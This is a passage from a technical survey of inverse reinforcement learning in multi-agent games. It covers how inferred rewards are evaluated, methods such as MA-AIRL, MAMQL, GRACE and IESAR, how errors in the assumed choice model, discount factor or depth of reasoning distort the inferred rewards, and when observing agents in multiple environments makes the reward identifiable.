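The most direct score is the correlation between the inferred and true rewards on the same moves. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't affect either correlation, but potential shaping can change both. In the two-state example, the plain and deposit rewards produce identical behaviour, yet their Pearson correlation over the agent's own moves is about −0.61. An inferred reward with a low correlation may therefore still predict behaviour well in the same environment.

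A second score, imitation quality, measures how much true reward is earned by the policy that most methods learn along with the reward. This is a weak test of the inferred reward, because a policy copied directly from the recordings could score just as well without inferring any reward.

Researchers can also train a new agent on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. A reward that differs from the original only by shaping and scale should pass this test in the same environment, at least with enough training. The test is much harder if the opponents change. Some researchers use a weaker test when retraining is difficult. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which describes a single-agent method, reports retraining results for a maze and a kitchen task, but for two higher-dimensional tasks it only checks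 whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones.

### Telling expert play from imitations

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which later papers often use as a baseline. MA-AIRL doesn't need a model of how the game responds to actions, as long as the researchers can run the game.

Each player has a policy and a discriminator. The policy starts as a rough copy of the expert's, and the discriminator is a neural network that estimates whether a move came from the expert or from the policy. In each round, the policies play the game together, the discriminators train on a mixture of expert and generated moves, and the policies train to produce moves that look more like the expert's. The process stops when the discriminators can no longer distinguish generated moves from expert ones.

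At that point an ordinary discriminator gives every move a 50% chance of being the expert's, so it contains no information about the reward. Yu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the discriminator's form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q).

Here the network learns f, and the algorithm can look up q, the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Suppose the expert takes an action 80% of the time, the policy takes it 50% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. The best estimate is D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, so exp(f) must be 0.8 and f is about −0.22. When the policy also reaches 80%, D falls to 0.5 but f stays the same.

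This f is the logarithm of the expert's probability, which is the plain reward from the two-state example. It is a rationalising reward, but usually not the training reward. To get closer to the training reward, Yu and colleagues split f into two parts,

f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and report g as the reward, leaving h to absorb the shaping. The recordings don't fully determine this split. Since g can depend on the action, any h can be paired with a g that gives the same f, at least when actions have predictable outcomes. The g that the algorithm finds therefore depends partly on the training procedure, which includes a penalty on large parameters in the reward network.

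With several players, the probability of a joint action is hard to compute. Yu and colleagues assume that the players behave as if they took turns revising their actions, each making a softmax response to the others' current actions, until the frequencies of their joint actions settled. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player instead responds to what the others do on average. The assumption of Yu and colleagues gives a simple formula for the probability of one player's action given the others' actions at that moment. Their method fits these probabilities separately for each player instead of fitting the joint probability, and they prove that the two approaches agree given enough data, provided the experts play this way.

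"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested MA-AIRL on simulated discs that push each other around a flat surface, using 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps. It compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, which uses an ordinary discriminator. In the competitive game, one agent tried to reach a landmark and an adversary tried to keep it away. The average Pearson correlation with the true reward was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL, and the average Spearman correlations were 0.72 and 0.54. In two cooperative games, MA-GAIL's Pearson correlations were 0.56 and 0.61, and MA-AIRL's were much higher. MA-AIRL also inferred closely correlated rewards for the cooperating agents, although nothing in the algorithm specified that they were cooperating.

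MA-AIRL recovered a reward that partly resembled the original, and it also imitated the experts well. In a cooperative game with three agents and three landmarks, the experts scored −43, MA-AIRL's policies −48, MA-GAIL's −53 and random play −391. In the competitive game, the learned policies faced expert opponents like those in the recordings, so the test can't show whether the inferred rewards would work against different opponents.

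### Good imitation with a poor match to the reward

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced MAMQL, which does not use a discriminator. It learns a Q-function for each player, averaged over the other players' possible actions, and derives the player's policy from it with the softmax rule. It then looks for a reward function that, when averaged over the other players' actions, is consistent with this Q-function. As Freihaut and Ramponi's formula showed, many reward functions have the same average.

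The method was tested on three games with trained experts and a short list of possible actions. In Gems, a grid game, each of two agents earns 1 for a gem of its own colour. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but the pair can collect them only by standing on them at the same time. The other games were *Overcooked* and a junction with four cars. The strongest baseline was IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that Haynam and colleagues extended to use all the players' actions.

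| Method | Gems | *Overcooked* | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with all players' actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also learned faster, taking 4,000 to 13,000 episodes compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the extended IQ-Learn. Haynam and colleagues report that its squared error in predicting the true reward was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. This is a relative improvement, so the error itself could still be large. The opponents didn't change in these tests.

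A later comparison suggests that MAMQL's inferred rewards can be far from the true ones even when its policies are good. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MAMQL, MA-AIRL and its own new method on three games with known rewards. In Spread, two agents cooperated to cover two landmarks. In Push, an attacker tried to reach a landmark guarded by an adversary. The third game was a version of Gems. The table gives the true return of each learned policy, followed by the Pearson correlation between the inferred and true rewards.

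| Method | Spread | Push (attacker) | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −21.6 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 (0.64) | −7.89 (0.58) | 0.52 (0.23) |
| MAMQL | −28.1 (−0.14) | −7.44 (0.00) | 2.59 (0.14) |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 (0.94) | −7.32 (0.85) | 2.95 (0.71) |

In Push, MAMQL's attacker earned more than MA-AIRL's and nearly as much as the expert, but its inferred reward had no correlation with the true one. Shaping might explain some of the mismatch, and the inferred reward may still have been a good rationalisation of the attacker's play. But a reader would have learned almost nothing from it about what the attacker had been trained to do. Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, after what they describe as a comprehensive search for good settings.

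Much of MA-UITD's advantage may come from its assumption that each agent's reward depends only on the state the agents arrive in, which removes most of the freedom to add shaping. The choice of inputs also helped, because in Spread the reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks, from which the true reward can be calculated almost directly. The other methods had the same information but allowed the reward to take more forms. Zhang and colleagues claim only to recover a reward compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true reward.

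MA-UITD can also handle continuous movement, which MAMQL can't. When the agents could move by any amount in any direction, the Pearson correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Push to 0.83 in Spread, but the Spearman correlations were only between 0.29 and 0.40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many moves had similar true rewards, so small errors could reverse their ranking. In the continuous version of Gems, the learned agents earned 3.98 each, more than the experts' 3.34, which is an imitation error even though the reward is higher. The experts had cooperated in half of the recordings and competed in the other half, so the learned agents probably cooperated more often.

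### Simulated robots, simulated fish and real mice

Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer the objectives of animals that move in groups, but their tests with a known reward involved only one agent at a time. They trained three simulated robots, a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker, rewarding distance covered and penalising effort. They then inferred a reward for each robot from 100 recordings and trained a new policy on it. The new policies earned 95% of the original return for the swimmer and the hopper, and 65% for the walker.

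The walker's new policy earned the highest total that the inferred reward allowed, but only 65% of the true return. The inferred reward was therefore at its maximum for walking well below the expert's standard. Wälchli and colleagues didn't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones directly, so even the 95% results show only that the inferred rewards were good enough to train with.

The group experiment had no true reward to recover, because its 25 simulated fish followed fixed rules. Each fish turned away from any fish that was too close, and otherwise lined up with nearby fish and approached more distant ones. Wälchli and colleagues adjusted the distances in these rules until the fish swam in a circle, and kept 50 recordings that scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect rotation. They then inferred a single reward function for all the fish and trained new fish on it. The new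 fish scored about 0.8 on average.

This successfully reproduces the behaviour. Wälchli and colleagues also conclude from the pattern of inferred rewards that the swimmers converge to their "preferred configuration". But the original fish only followed turning rules and had no preferences. Like the bottle cap, they had a behavioural objective but did not pursue a goal.

Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD to data from five pairs of real mice. Each pair got a reward only when both mice went to the same zone of an arena, and in each pair one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. They allowed each mouse's inferred reward to depend on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred reward depended mostly on their own position, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner. The difference between leaders and followers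 at short distances was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

As with the monkeys, the experimenters knew which behaviour they rewarded but not what each mouse valued. They rewarded the mice for being in the same zone, but the inferred reward had no term for this. The distance term may have partly captured it, since two mice in the same zone are close together. A follower that stayed near its partner only to get food could then look like one that valued company. The tests on trained agents show that the method can work when the true reward has roughly the assumed form, but they can't show that a mouse's reward has that form.

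### Rewards written as code

The rewards in these experiments were mostly neural networks, which are hard to read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. The method is for a single agent with no opponents.

The method gives the language model some expert trajectories and some random ones, and the model writes several programs that should give expert states higher rewards. The method scores each program with the same kind of discriminator formula that MA-AIRL uses. The model then receives the states that a program misclassified and writes a corrected version. After many rounds of keeping the best programs and revising them, the method can train an agent on the top-scoring program and add that agent's play to the non-expert examples, in case the agent has found a way to earn reward without behaving like the expert.

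Sapora and colleagues evaluated the inferred reward programs mainly by training new agents on them. On four simulated robots, these agents earned between 77% and 98% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. On a set of grid puzzles, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task, while the older imitation method GAIL used 2,000. When the task was to go to a red ball, agents trained with GRACE succeeded every time and those trained with GAIL succeeded 35% of the time.

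In one puzzle about opening a door, agents trained on the inferred code succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 39% for those trained on the true reward. The true reward is given only for success, whereas the inferred code can also reward progress. An inferred reward can therefore do better than the original in a retraining test because it is different. One of the programs, for example, gives 100 for facing the target object and, at every other step, 1 divided by one plus the distance to it. This isn't potential-based shaping, so in general it could change which policy is best. Here it probably doesn't, because an agent that waited next to the target for a whole 100-step episode would get only about 50.

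Readable code makes some mistakes easy to spot. In a puzzle that required opening two doors in order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, which required moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant bad example easily fixes these errors, but a person must first notice them or an agent must come across them by chance.

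The program for the hopping robot is harder to interpret. It gives a large bonus for positive values of feature 5, which is forward speed in the standard version of the task, so it includes a central part of the true reward. It also has bonuses and penalties for eight other features, which its comments justify by differences between the typical values in the expert's states and in the learners' states. These terms describe how the expert hops, and a reader can't tell from the code alone which of them correspond to anything in the training reward.

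The language model's prior knowledge also narrows the possible rewards, much as choosing features in advance does. To check that the model wasn't simply relying on memorized published tasks, Sapora and colleagues designed three new puzzles. Agents trained on the true reward made real progress on only one, which required opening the door that matches a key. They succeeded on that puzzle 79% of the time, compared with 35% for agents trained on the inferred reward code.

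### When the opponents change

None of these multi-agent tests used the inferred rewards against a different kind of opponent, where the theory predicts the most trouble. Bergerault and colleagues prove that more data can't always fix this. They study games in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds. In some of these games, if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of bringing the first player within a certain distance of its best result, however many recordings there are.

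Fu and colleagues split a game into single-agent problems by fixing the other players' policies to those seen in the recordings. Their method, IESAR, therefore doesn't have to compute equilibria. They prove that the recorded policies form an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards, so in that sense the rewards explain the behaviour.

In a continuous game in which an adversary tries to keep an agent away from a landmark, the method's policies had a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the experts and 41.3 for random play. Fu and colleagues chose regret as the main score because reward ambiguity makes rewards difficult to compare directly. Despite their low regret, the policies did not behave like the experts. The agent's return averaged −6.5, compared with −3.8 for the expert, and varied widely between runs.

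The problem with the inferred rewards is clearest in the game of chicken, where two drivers approach a junction and each either swerves or goes straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each, and if both swerve, they get nothing. Fu and colleagues gave their method recordings in which driver 1 always swerved and driver 2 always went straight.

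The method inferred that driver 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever driver 2 does, and that driver 2 gets 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, whatever driver 1 does. These rewards explain the recordings perfectly but leave out the danger of a crash. If driver 2 followed its inferred reward against someone who never swerved, it would still go straight and lose 10. The recordings never showed driver 2 facing an opponent who went straight, and the method assumed that the opponent's action made no difference.

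Fu and colleagues then ran a test in which the opponents changed. Four simulated bidders competed in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The researchers inferred the first bidder's reward from its bids, then lowered the average value the other three placed on the item. They let the bidders settle into a new equilibrium, with the first bidder using the inferred reward, and measured the first bidder's true payoff.

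| First bidder's strategy | Original auction | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Repeat the old strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Optimise a reward inferred as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Optimise a reward with one unknown number | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, and against the new opponents it did no better than repeating the old strategy. The last version did almost as well as the true reward. It assumed that the bidder gets the item's value minus the price if it wins and nothing if it loses, which left only the bidder's average valuation to infer. The two inferred rewards had performed much more similarly in the original auction, so testing only there would have hidden most of the difference.

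In this case the method recovered the original reward, since the inferred valuations came close to the true ones. It could do so because the assumed structure specified how the other bidders' actions affect the payoff, even in situations absent from the recordings. Fu and colleagues could specify this because an auction has published rules. For the attacker in Push or a mouse following its partner, the observer would also have to infer how the other agent's actions affect the reward.

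## What happens when the agent does not choose as the method assumes?

The method that inferred a bidder's valuation in the auction assumed that the bidder bid close to optimally. If the bidder had habitually bid too much, the method would have inferred too high a valuation. All of IRL has this problem. Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it chooses, so an observer who is wrong about how the agent chooses will usually be wrong about what it wants.

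### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about an agent's reward function without assuming anything about how the agent chooses. Their choice model, which they call a planner, turns a reward function into a policy and can contain any bias or mistake. The observer knows the policy exactly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

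For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Reversing signs gives a less contrived explanation. A shooter who scores on every attempt may want to score and always pick the best action, or may want to miss and always pick the worst action for that purpose. The softmax rule has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of every reward and of λ leaves the behaviour unchanged. IRL methods avoid it only by assuming that λ is positive.

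Watching the shooter in more environments wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both make the same predictions in all of them. Someone who only wants to predict the shooter can therefore ignore the difference. But it matters to someone who wants to help the shooter, because a teammate who thought the shooter wanted to miss would try to spoil the shot.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner could take the action with the highest immediate reward. Every explanation has to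 contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and this one contains little else. Penalising long running times as well as long programs doesn't rule it out.

A realistic account of a person also has to describe that person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue, but do not prove, that the intended explanation is probably longer than the useless ones. The sign reversal is a more solid result because it requires only a programming language in which a minus sign takes little code, and no claim about how complicated people are.

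IRL may still be possible under the theorem, but it needs some information about the planner from elsewhere. One source is normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for judgements about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the agent's systematic mistakes.

Another source of evidence about the agent's objective is its internal workings. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The call fits both explanations, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this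 hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. The observer would still have to establish that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one.

### Which errors matter

In practice, researchers pick a standard choice model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The weaker of their two requirements for the inferred reward is that it has the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

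| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Softmax on the optimal Q | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Wrong λ only |
| Entropy version of softmax | No simple description | Wrong λ only |

An observer who only needs the best policy can fairly safely assume that the player chooses by softmax on the optimal Q-values. Suppose a player takes the best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks a route at random. This isn't softmax behaviour, but the observer would still identify the best route, though they could not trust the inferred differences between the other routes.

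None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate first showed this for the case where the inferred reward must agree exactly with the true reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, contrary to what they had expected. They used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, and actions affect what happens next, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward.

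In the two-state example, an observer who believes that γ is 0.89 when it is 0.9 can still pick any value v for each state and find a reward function that fits. But this function contains an unintended bonus of 0.01 × v for entering each state. As with a real change in γ, the effect is slight if the values are around 10 and overwhelming if they are around 1,000.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards may help. In this example, an observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the state would infer that being in B is worth 1.56 more than being in A, when the correct difference is 1.54. But this assumption helps only if the true reward has that form.

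The same theorem holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions. Suppose an attempt to switch states earns 1,000 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The average reward is 0 if attempts succeed 50% of the time and 20 if they succeed 51% of the time, so a small error about the success rate can create or hide a large reward.

Even a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. If an agent chooses one action 50.1% of the time and the observer estimates 49.9%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the rewards, so this counts as a complete failure even though the agent barely prefers one action to the other.

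In a game, how the environment responds to a player's actions depends partly on the other player's policy. An observer can therefore make the same kind of error by misjudging what a player expects the opponent to do.

### Unknown randomness

For a single agent, a wrong λ (often called the temperature) only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. The same is true in a game if both players are equally noisy. In the dot-and-bar game, doubling all the payoffs and raising λ from 0.5 to 1 leaves the softmax equilibrium unchanged, so the observer can't tell whether the players are noisier or their payoffs are smaller.

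*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates the rewards and λ together in zero-sum games, assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. The method counts how often each player takes each action, then uses the softmax rule to turn the odds between actions into linear equations. Solving these by least squares gives the weights divided by λ.

Separating the weights from λ requires knowing the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the true size is 1 and the least-squares answer has a size of 0.5, λ must be 2. There must also be enough independent equations to determine every weight, and the players must not be choosing uniformly at random.

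Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, five features, true weights of size 1 and a true λ of 2. They used 10,000 samples and compared the method with a standard one that must be given λ.

| Method | λ | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind method | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.503 |
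| Standard method | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the correct λ makes the weights half as large, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and assuming twice the correct λ gives an error of 1. The blind method probably beat the standard method with the correct λ because it was given the exact size of the weights.

Virk and colleagues proved that the errors in both the weights and λ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving the errors takes four times as much data. Their simulations closely matched this rate. The rate also held in a simulated game with eight states, even when the method had to estimate how the state responded to the players' actions.

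With this method, the observer needs to know the size of the weights instead of λ. If the true size is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the estimate of λ is 0.4 instead of 2, but the ratios between the weights, which are often what the observer wants, stay correct. The method also assumes that both players have the same λ. If one player is noisier than the other, the ratios could be wrong too.

### The wrong depth of reasoning

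A softmax equilibrium allows players to make mistakes, but it assumes that each correctly anticipates how often the other will make them. Suppose the dot-player aims for the top 60% of the time, and the observer knows that λ is 0.5 and that getting past at the bottom is worth 1. If the dot-player expects the bar to guard the top 60% of the time, as in the equilibrium, getting past at the top must be worth 2. If the dot-player expects the bar to guard both places equally, it must be worth 1.4. If the dot-player reasons that the bar-player will guard the top 80% of the time, it must be worth 5.

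*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) infers this depth of reasoning along with the reward. A level-0 player seeks immediate reward and treats the other player as a stationary object. A level-1 player makes a softmax response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. For each recording, the algorithm starts by treating every level as equally likely, then raises the probability of the levels that best predict each move. It then adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded moves more likely, given these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

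Tian and colleagues first recovered weights that correlated strongly with the true ones in simulated games of Pac-Man and motorway merging. They call the comparison with other methods in these games a sanity check, because the simulated players followed the same model as Tian and colleagues' method. They then fitted the weights to 30 recordings of real drivers merging and tested them on another 15. One alternative method assumed every driver was at level 1. The other assigned the drivers leader and follower roles and treated the other car's recorded path as known in advance.

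| Assumption | Average distance from the real trajectories | Correct predictions of who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

These percentages are rough because there were only 15 test recordings, but the differences are large. When both simulated drivers were at level 1, for example, they tended to yield at first and got stuck.

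The inferred preferences also depended on the assumption. With inferred levels, the driver already in the lane appeared to care mainly about progress and comfort, and much less about safety. With everyone at level 1, the same driver's main concerns appeared to be safety and comfort. With leader and follower roles, the result varied with the algorithm's random starting point, emphasising safety in some runs and progress in others. Tian and colleagues find their own result plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. The better predictions support their model as a whole, but the inferred weights can't be checked directly because nobody knows the drivers' true weights.

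The model assumes that a driver's level stays fixed during an encounter. Tian and colleagues noticed that this may be wrong at the start, when drivers seem to compete briefly over who will dominate.

### The wrong planning horizon

A driver who brakes late may not mind a near miss, or may not be looking far ahead. If a driver's discount factor γ is 0.9, a collision penalty of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now. A driver with γ = 1 and a collision penalty of 3.5 would give the collision the same weight. But when the collision is five steps away, the first driver's penalty counts for about 5.9, while the second's is still 3.5. Recordings can therefore separate foresight from preferences if they show how the driver responds to dangers at various distances.

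Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, infer a separate discount factor for each player and the other unknown parts of the cost, such as the player's destination. Their algorithm starts with a guess for these values, solves for a Nash equilibrium, compares the resulting paths with the recorded ones, and adjusts the values to reduce the difference. In this equilibrium, each player chooses a whole path at the start instead of reacting along the way. They assume this to keep the calculation manageable, and they suggest it as one reason why the model didn't fit real traffic exactly.

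One test used two simulated short-sighted delivery robots crossing a junction diagonally, with 2,500 noisy sets of observations. Another used a real encounter between two pedestrians and two cars in Aachen, Germany. Inferring the discount factors instead of fixing them all at 1 reduced the average error in the reconstructed paths by about 33%. Some improvement was likely in any case, because the more flexible model can always set its discount factors to 1.

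In one trial with the robots, the method recovered the discount factors to within 0.3%. But when Armstrong and colleagues fixed the costs and all other parameters at their true values and varied only the two discount factors, many pairs fitted almost equally well. As long as both were above about 0.5 and similar to each other, their exact values made little difference to the paths. They attribute this to the symmetry of the crossing. For this test, they added a small penalty that favoured discount factors near 1, although they could equally have favoured short-sightedness.

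### Players who are still learning

An agent that is still learning may fit none of these models, because its policy is still changing. Suppose the dot-player has adapted to a bar that guards the top 50% of the time, and so aims there 73% of the time. The bar-player then starts guarding the top 80% of the time. An observer who recorded their play before the dot-player adjusted, and assumed it was an equilibrium, would infer that getting past at the top is worth 6.5 instead of 2.

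*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a single learner under two assumptions. The weaker one is only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears. The observer can then identify a good action by assuming that the learner's latest choice in each situation is the best one. No method can guarantee more, because if a learner takes the same action every time, the observer cannot tell whether the alternatives are worthless or just as good.

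The stronger assumption is that the learner follows the softmax rule and that its reward estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer can then infer the rewards by applying the softmax rule to the learner's average behaviour over the whole record. Suppose λ is 1 and the learner picks the better of two actions 50% of the time for the first 100 choices and 80% of the time after that. The true difference in reward is 1.39. The observer would infer 1.21 after 1,000 choices and 1.37 after 10,000, because the early choices become a smaller part of the record.

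Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on this error, but the bounds are weaker when the learner rarely takes some actions. The observer must also know λ. In problems with several states, the method recovers Q instead of the reward, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

The choices an agent makes early in learning can distort an average, but they can also be evidence of its objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a setting called "learning from a learner", in which the observer sees a series of policies and looks for a reward function that explains each change from one to the next.

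Suppose the dot-player is a program that starts by aiming for the top half the time, while the bar guards it half the time. Ordinary IRL would conclude that the program is indifferent. But the program learns by gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly changes its policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Let θ be the logarithm of its odds of aiming for the top. Each update then changes θ by

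α × p(1 − p) × (value of the top − value of the bottom),

where α is the learning rate and p is the probability of aiming for the top. If α is 0.1 and θ rises by 0.0125, the top must be worth 0.5 more than the bottom, which is correct. The observer has learned this from a single update, before the program has developed a visible preference.

This calculation uses the program's internal parameter, θ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) considers the harder case where the observer sees only states and actions. In this example, the observer would need hundreds of thousands of attempts both before and after the update to detect such a small change in the program's choices. The method also assumes that the agent learns by gradient ascent and that the observer knows the learning rate. An observer who assumed a learning rate of 0.2 would infer a difference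 of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the scale is again ambiguous if the learning rate is unknown.

In a game, an observer can learn more about the payoffs while the players are still learning than after they have settled into an equilibrium. If the bar-player now starts guarding the top 80% of the time, a shot at the bottom becomes worth 0.4 more than a shot at the top, and the program's next update lowers θ by about 0.01. The observer now has two equations for the payoffs at the top and the bottom. If a blocked shot earns nothing, the only solution is the correct payoffs, 2 and 1. If both players had already settled into an equilibrium, the observer would have had only one equation.

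## What extra observations would settle the reward?

When one equation leaves two payoffs unknown, determining them requires observing the agent in a different situation while its reward stays the same. For a single agent, the discount factor or the way the environment responds to actions could change. In a game, the opponent could also change.

### The same reward in two environments

Cao and colleagues proved that two policies can be enough. Suppose two softmax agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. The observer knows λ, both policies, both discount factors and both environments. The formula for the feasible reward set must give the same reward for both agents, so

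λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

The only unknowns are the two value functions, v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns.

In the two-state example, the agent chose B 80% of the time when γ was 0.9, and the observer couldn't tell how much better it was to be in B than in A. Suppose a second agent with the same reward has a γ of 0 and chooses B 50% of the time from either state. The log odds of choosing B are 1.39 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The whole difference comes from the value the first agent places on the future, 0.9 × [v₁(B) − v₁(A)], so being in B must be worth 1.54 more to it than being in A. This rules out both the plain reward and the deposit reward. Apart from an arbitrary constant added to every reward, the only reward function that fits both agents is the one that depends only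 on the state.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' requirement into one that is easy to check. The observer writes the equations as a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank never reaches 2n because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

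Three of the four equations in the two-state example are independent, and the fourth can be used to test whether the agents share a reward. Suppose the second agent chose B 50% of the time from A but 60% of the time from B. The 50% figure would imply that being in B is worth 1.54 more than being in A, and the 60% figure would imply 1.09 more, so no reward function could explain both agents.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the rank test is the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique for a single agent. An environment that forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states therefore fails the test.

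Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can have a large effect. This happens when the two situations are nearly alike. If the second agent's γ were 0.89, it would choose B 79.75% of the time. An observer who measured 78.75% would conclude that being in B is worth 7.6 more than being in A. With a γ of 0, the same one-percentage-point error changes the answer only from 1.54 to 1.58. Rolland and colleagues add that if an observer has only estimated how the environments work, tiny errors can change the rank, so the test can mislead.

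Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with a state variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or a stock price. An agent that gets a bonus on sunny days behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can affect the weather. The ambiguity is harmless until the agent gains a way to affect the variable. When the monkeys in Jiang and colleagues' study played against a recording, the bar's position was such a variable, so no amount of this play could show whether a monkey liked the bar to be high or low for its own sake. A live goalie moves the bar in response to the puck, which gives the shooter some influence over the bar.

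However, an observer may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents is enough to find the optimal policy in a third environment.

### Letting the observer choose the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, an observer who chooses suitable environments can identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant, without the softmax assumption.

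Amin and Singh use a binary search. For example, suppose A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, which sets the scale and the constant, and the observer wants to know the value of C, which is really 0.6. The observer offers an optimal agent a choice between C for certain and a gamble that leads to B with probability p and to A otherwise. The agent takes C when p is 0.5 and the gamble when p is 0.75, so C must be worth between 0.5 and 0.75. If the observer keeps setting p to the middle of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, and ten choices narrow it to about 0.001.

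This search requires that the observer can create any environment. If only some environments are available, the observer can learn no more than the agent's behaviour in all of them would reveal. In that case, Amin and Singh look for the few environments that shrink the feasible reward set the most, because each observation may be hard to obtain.

### Counting equations in a game

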